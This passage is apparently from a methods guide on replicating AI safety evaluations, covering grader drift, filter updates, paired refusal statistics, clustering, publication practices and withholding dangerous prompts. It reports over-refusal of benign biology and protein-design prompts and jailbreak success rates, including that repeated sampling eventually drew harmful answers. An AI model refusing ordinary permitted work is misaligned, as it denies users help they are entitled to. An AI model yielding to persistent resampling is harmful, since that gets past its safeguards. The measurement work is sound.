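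Some of those changes came from the grader rather than the model. On the same stored responses from Llama 3.1 8B, one grader found changes on 32% of prompts and another on 27%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, probably because the model had no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable quotation.

Sampling settings can also shift the average. Bang and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark on which hallucination rates rose from 26% to 34% when its developers sampled from the model's likely next words instead of always taking the most likely one. In attack tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Beyer and colleagues got success rates between 71% and 85% with set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. Leaving out the system prompt lowered the rate to 47%. If a paper reports only the model's name and the attack, anyone repeating the test has to make all of these choices themselves.

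Graders change too. Artificial Analysis replaced the graders on three of its tests in August 2026. Because graders can change, Souly and colleagues released a small downloadable grader alongside the one that relies on a commercial model. Developers also revise their own test sets between releases, so a new system card may report a different test under the same heading as the old one.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

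A filter can change while the model's name stays the same. At launch, Claude Fable 5's filters blocked almost all biology queries. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a retrained filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology queries caused about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model after the update in the company's tests.

Suppose 40 of 200 harmless biology questions set off the filter in July. If the update reduced this number by the same 85%, six would set it off in late August. A tester who counted each block as a refusal would correctly measure an over-refusal rate of 20% in July and 3% in late August, even though the product was called Fable 5 on both dates.

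Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with a new model and several changes to the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic kept the biology safeguards from Fable 5. It began letting users look for vulnerabilities in source code, but set a wider safety margin elsewhere because the new model was more capable. Anthropic also reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

If a tester found fewer refusals of harmless security questions in September than in June, the cause could therefore be the model, the new permission or a more accurate filter. Labelling filter blocks separately would help, as with Fable 5's benchmark scores. A researcher with vetted access could also compare Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1, which are the same two models with looser safeguards.

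A developer's documents can also change after publication. Anthropic revised the system card for Fable 5 after changing one safeguard, so that requests about developing advanced language models now trigger a switch to an Opus model. A replicator needs the version that was current on the day of the original test.

### A paired comparison on 500 prompts

Suppose systems A and B each receive the same 500 harmful prompts once:

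| | B refuses | B complies |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 445 | 25 |
| A complies | 10 | 20 |

A refuses 470 prompts (94%) and B refuses 455 (91%), a gap of three points. If the two results came from separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the gap would be 1.66 points and the 95% interval would run from −0.3 to 6.3, which includes zero.

But the systems behaved alike on 465 of the prompts, and those tell us nothing about which one refuses more. Let b be the number of prompts that only A refused, c the number that only B refused, and n the total. Then

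gap = (b − c) / n

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n.

With b = 25 and c = 10, the standard error is 1.18 points and the interval runs from 0.7 to 5.3. If the systems were equally likely to refuse, each of the 35 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur 1.7% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. Readers can do it only if the tester publishes the result for each prompt, because b and c can't be worked out from the totals of 94% and 91%.

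Weidener and colleagues compared three versions of Claude Opus in this way, using the most common result of five runs for each prompt. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused the same prompts out of the 141 tested. Opus 4.7 added the 23 refusals described earlier and answered none of the prompts that Opus 4.6 had refused. If Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were equally cautious, the chance of a split this uneven would be about one in four million.

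A correct finding can still fail to replicate. If A's true lead is three points and someone draws 500 new prompts, the new interval will include zero about 28% of the time. Comparing the two estimates is a better test. After a first result of three points, chance alone could produce a second result anywhere from about −0.3 to 6.3, so a replication that finds a one-point lead doesn't contradict the original.

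### Repeated runs and related prompts

Larsen found that up to 28% of prompts change labels, but refusal rates can still be meaningful because many of the changes cancel out. Suppose a system always refuses 400 of 500 prompts and has an even chance of refusing each of the other 100. Its refusal rate averages 90%, and two runs on the same prompts will usually differ by less than three points.

Running each prompt several times reduces this noise but can't remove the luck in which prompts the tester happened to choose. If p is a prompt's own chance of refusal, the standard error for a claim about new prompts, with n prompts and k runs of each, is

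SE = √( ( variance of p across prompts + average of p(1 − p) / k ) / n ).

In the example, the variance of p is 0.04 and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.05.

| Test | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 prompts, one run each | 1.34 points |
| 500 prompts, five runs each | 1.00 point |
| 500 prompts, unlimited runs | 0.89 points |
| 2,500 prompts, one run each | 0.60 points |

If the claim is about harmful requests in general, new prompts are therefore a better use of 2,000 extra responses than more runs. Repeated runs are the right choice for testing whether a persistent user will eventually succeed. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B. Their language-model grader counted no successes with one response per request, but at least one success on half of the requests with 100 responses each.

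Related prompts also provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. Suppose the 500 prompts given to A and B were 100 requests in five wordings each. If the A-minus-B results for two wordings of a request have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the gap is multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, or 3. With this adjustment, which statisticians call clustering, the standard error of the three-point gap grows from 1.18 to 2.04 points. The interval then runs from −1.0 to 7.0, so the difference between the systems may be due to chance.

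### One odds ratio, two intervals

The choice of cluster depends on what the claim is about. Weidener and colleagues estimated that, after adjusting for task type and risk level, the odds of refusing their protein-design prompts (refusals divided by other responses) were 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the 14 models from other companies.

| Responses grouped by | 95% interval for the odds ratio | What the interval supports |
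|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 15 to 30 | The same 18 models would differ on new prompts written under the same rules |
| Model | 6 to 78 | Other models from the same sources would differ on prompts like these |

The analysis uses 12,684 responses, which is plenty for judging how the result might change with different prompts. But it includes only 18 models, which limits how precisely it can estimate the effect of a model coming from Anthropic. Adding a thousand prompts would do little to narrow the second, wider interval. Weidener and colleagues call that interval the honest answer, and it is the right one to use for any general statement about Anthropic's models.

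Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because the method works best with many unrelated clusters. One side of the comparison has four models from one company, three of which refused almost exactly 75% of the prompts. Neither interval applies after Anthropic changes its filters.

The single odds ratio also combines very different results for benign and borderline prompts. Anthropic's models refused 43.8% of benign prompts and the others refused 12.9%, an odds ratio of about 5. On borderline prompts the rates were 93.1% and 16.5%, an odds ratio of about 68. A replication with a different mix of benign and borderline prompts could therefore get a very different overall ratio even if no model had changed.

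### What to publish

Each kind of replication needs different material:

| Publish | So that others can |
|---|---|
| Every response, with its label, prompt number and run number | Regrade, pair results and adjust for clustering |
| The definition of refusal or hallucination, the grader's version and instructions, and a sample of human labels | Apply the same grader or show where it fails |
| The prompts, with related ones marked | Rerun the test |
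| The model's exact version, provider, test dates, system prompt, sampling settings and filters | Recreate the set-up, or explain why a rerun differs |
| The number of attempts per prompt and how they combine into one result | Give a rival system or method the same chance |
| The rules for writing, choosing and rejecting prompts | Draw new prompts |

Without an exact definition a replicator has to guess, as with the two versions of Weidener and colleagues' headline refusal rate.

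*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* proposes that papers also state whether a model is due for retirement and how others can repeat the work afterwards. Storing the model's responses is the best safeguard, because people can regrade them after the model is gone. Testing a downloadable model alongside the closed one gives later researchers at least one test they can rerun.

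If releasing everything is impractical, a summary still helps. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), a study of which kinds of fact models invent, includes tables that let readers check its totals and correlations without running a model. Readers can catch arithmetic mistakes this way, but not wrong labels. The cardiology study goes further by releasing its data and code and recording a cryptographic hash of every frozen file.

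### Prompts that should stay private

Publishing everything would sometimes do harm. A list of dangerous requests and the systems that answered them would help people who want to misuse those systems, and publishing the answers might do more harm. Publishing a held-out set also spoils it for testing later models.

Weidener and colleagues withheld the text of the 15 openly harmful prompts in their positive control, along with the full responses. For each prompt, they published an identifier, a hash, the criteria it met and whether each model refused. A researcher who obtains the text through an approved channel can use the hash to confirm that it is the original. Everyone else can recalculate the refusal rates but can't check whether a prompt was harmful or a label correct. Someone who guesses the wording of a short prompt can also confirm the guess with the hash, so a benchmark builder who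 uses standard templates should add a secret random string to each prompt before hashing it.

Outsiders can sometimes check a result without the original prompts. If the results are labeled by prompt number, they can compare two systems prompt by prompt, and if the selection rules are clear enough, they can write new prompts. New prompts are a stronger check in one respect, because they would also expose an unlucky or biased choice of originals. But if the new result disagrees, someone with access to both sets has to find out whether the new prompts were easier.

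Souly and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing prompts that were safe to publish. A person with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour, so a leaked answer would add little danger. But such prompts can't test whether a model will reveal information that is hard to find elsewhere, which is what worries governments most about biology and cyberattacks.

For those subjects, a second group could rerun and regrade the test under a confidentiality agreement and publish its own rates. MLCommons already keeps internal records of how it created, configured and checked each attack in its benchmark, so an outside group would have the material it needed. The group should be free to publish any disagreement, and it should label a sample of responses before seeing the original labels, because graders who know the expected label tend to assign it.
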